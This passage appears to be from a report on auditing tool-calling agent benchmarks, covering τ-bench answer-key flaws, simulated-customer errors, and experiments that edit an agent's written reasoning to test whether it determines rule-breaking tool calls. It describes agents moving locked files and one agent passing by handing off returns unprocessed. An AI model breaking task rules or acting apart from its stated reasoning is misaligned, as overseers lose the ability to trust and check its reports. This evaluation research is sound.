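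| Domain | Agent | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5 | 45.3 → 62.6 | 78.9 → 82.0 |
| Airline | Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 → 56.0 | 72.1 → 80.3 |
| Airline | Qwen3-235B | 49.3 → 63.3 | 58.5 → 78.2 |
| Retail | GPT-5 | 77.1 → 76.5 | 81.4 → 83.0 |
| Retail | Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.3 → 78.3 | 82.3 → 81.0 |
| Retail | Qwen3-235B | 64.3 → 71.6 | 66.9 → 77.7 |

Correcting the tasks changed GPT-5's airline score by 34 points without any safeguard, about twice the 17.3 points that the safeguard added on the original tasks. On the corrected tasks, the safeguard added only 3.1 points. The paper describes the safeguard's gains as consistently larger on the corrected tasks, but they are larger in only four of the six rows.

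The safeguard asks the customer to confirm each write, which gives the customer a chance to supply a detail the original script left vague. This question adds less once the script is clear, which may explain GPT-5's smaller gain. If so, part of the original gain came from compensating for a faulty test.

Correcting an answer key can also mean choosing one reading of an ambiguous rule. Cuadron and colleagues removed a $150 certificate from the answer key for one airline task because the customer did not want to change or cancel the flight. Cao describes what may be the same task with a key that awards the certificate.

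In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks: A Validity Audit of Tool-Calling Evaluation*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 112 runs by a Kimi agent on the later τ²-bench. The paper labels these runs as retail. The experts disagreed with 11 of the benchmark's verdicts, about one in ten. They judged that eight runs marked as failures should have passed and three marked as passes should have failed. These errors partly cancel, so the overall score is only five tasks too low, but a task-by-task comparison can be wrong on all 11.

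In one of the false failures, a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the answer key listed $1,628, which included the cancelled reservations. (This is an airline task, so the paper's label can't be right for every run.) In one of the false passes, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the case to a human without trying to process the returns. The agent passed because the database stayed unchanged, which matched the answer key.

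The telecom tasks seem less flawed. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found no major problems and five minor ones in the 114 telecom tasks. According to Sierra, τ³-bench includes fixes to all three domains, many of them from outside audits by Amazon and others. New tests should use τ³-bench, and comparisons with older results should state which version of the benchmark produced each score.

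### Which customer the agent faced

Simulated customers make mistakes too. When Barres and colleagues reviewed conversations from τ²-bench, they found errors by the simulated customer in 47 percent of airline, 40 percent of retail and 16 percent of telecom conversations. Most were harmless, but 13 percent of airline, 12 percent of retail and 6 percent of telecom conversations contained an error that made the task impossible to complete. For the 50 airline tasks, that rate amounts to six or seven tasks, which is as large as some of the gains reported in published tests. Newer simulators may be more reliable. In the banking tasks of *τ-Knowledge* (2026), reviewers found such an error in only four of 194 conversations.

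If these customer errors affect every arm equally, they mostly add noise. But a check that makes the agent ask more questions gives the customer more chances to make them, which would make the check look worse than it is.

The choice of simulator affects the agent's measured success even when the simulated customer follows the script. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a GPT-4o agent's success rate on retail tasks differed by nearly nine points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports a success rate on τ²-bench tasks of 61 percent with human customers and between 7 and 70 percent with simulated ones, depending on the simulator.

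*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated customers volunteered more information at the start and pushed back less when a conversation went badly. This is a particular problem for tasks where the agent should refuse, because an agent that refuses a polite simulated passenger may still give in to a real one who keeps arguing. A test with simulators could therefore understate both the risk of the agent giving in and the benefit of a policy check.

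Using the same customer simulator in every arm is necessary but not enough, because JevAct's telecom gain disappeared when another model played the customer in both arms. An operator should repeat the comparison with a second simulator and see whether the gain remains, even if the scores differ. Before relying on a check with real passengers, the operator should also test it in some conversations with people.

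### Changing the reasoning and watching the call

Even a complete set of experimental arms shows only that the full check helps on average. To find out whether an agent's reasoning determines a particular tool call, an operator can change the reasoning and see whether the call changes. Reading the reasoning is not enough, because text that fits an action may not have produced it, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) notes for robots that write out their plans.

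For the passenger's ticket, the operator saves a conversation just before the agent decides on the write call, edits the agent's note, and has the model continue from there:

| Edit | Result if the reasoning determines the call |
|---|---|
| Remove a correct note | The agent cancels more often |
| Change the note to conclude that the ticket qualifies | The agent cancels |
| Insert a correct note where the agent had cancelled | The agent refuses |

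If the agent acts the same way whatever the note says, the note did not determine the decision. The model's output varies, so the operator should generate the next step many times for each version and compare how often the agent takes each action. A fourth version, with an irrelevant note of equal length, checks whether any edit, regardless of content, changes the agent's behavior. The experiment described earlier, on what agents tell customers, included a similar control for its rewrites of the agent's messages.

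Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran such tests on agents that issue commands in a small file system. The agent had to archive unlocked log files and never touch a locked one. From time to time, a message announced that a file's lock had been switched, without giving its new state, so the agent had to work that out from the history. The researchers saved 400 decision points for each of two small Qwen models and varied the text before the next command. The table counts commands that broke the rule, out of all attempts to move or delete a file that was available:

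| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 23 of 28 | 10 of 25 |
| A correct table of all the locks | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

The dots, which controlled for the amount of text, had no effect. Fluent reasoning about the wrong situation didn't help either. More surprisingly, agents given the correct table attempted many more moves and often moved files it listed as locked, so total violations hardly fell for one model and rose for the other. Seeing the right facts was not enough without reasoning that connected them to the rule. The airline display described earlier may have worked so well because it also showed which writes the rules prohibited.

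Mouseli and Moayedi then built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the model's reasoning between them. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the file in 43, although the history still showed the lock. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in none of 104 pairs with its own reasoning and in 41 with the swapped reasoning. If a service agent behaves the same way, a mistaken note in its reasoning that the passenger booked yesterday could lead it to cancel the booking, even with the true booking date in the conversation.

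The effect of an edit depends on how much of the note the operator changes. When the researchers changed only the statements about the lock and left the rest of the reasoning alone, the action changed in just one pair. The models seem to have followed the conclusion and the plan. So changing one "No" to "Yes" in the passenger's note may have no effect if the note still ends with "Do not cancel."

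Another test keeps the note the same but changes the facts after it. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly listed a file as unlocked, and a later event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 31 cases when it could see its old notes and in 10 when it could not. When it could see the notes, fresh reasoning reduced the number from 31 to 21. The retail agent that tried an exchange after a return made a similar mistake.

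Both models are small and come from the same developer, and nobody was pleading with them to break the rule. When the file's lock had been switched once before the decision, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) provides a clearer counterexample, from a robot model. Correcting the model's reasoning as it acted raised the share of correct statements about its intended action from 68.8 to 85.9 percent. The robot's movements changed when the text changed, but in no clear relation to the corrections. Whether an agent acts on its written reasoning therefore needs to be tested for each model.

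Operators can run these tests on think-tool notes or on the built-in reasoning of open models, but not on the built-in reasoning of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because operators never see its raw text.
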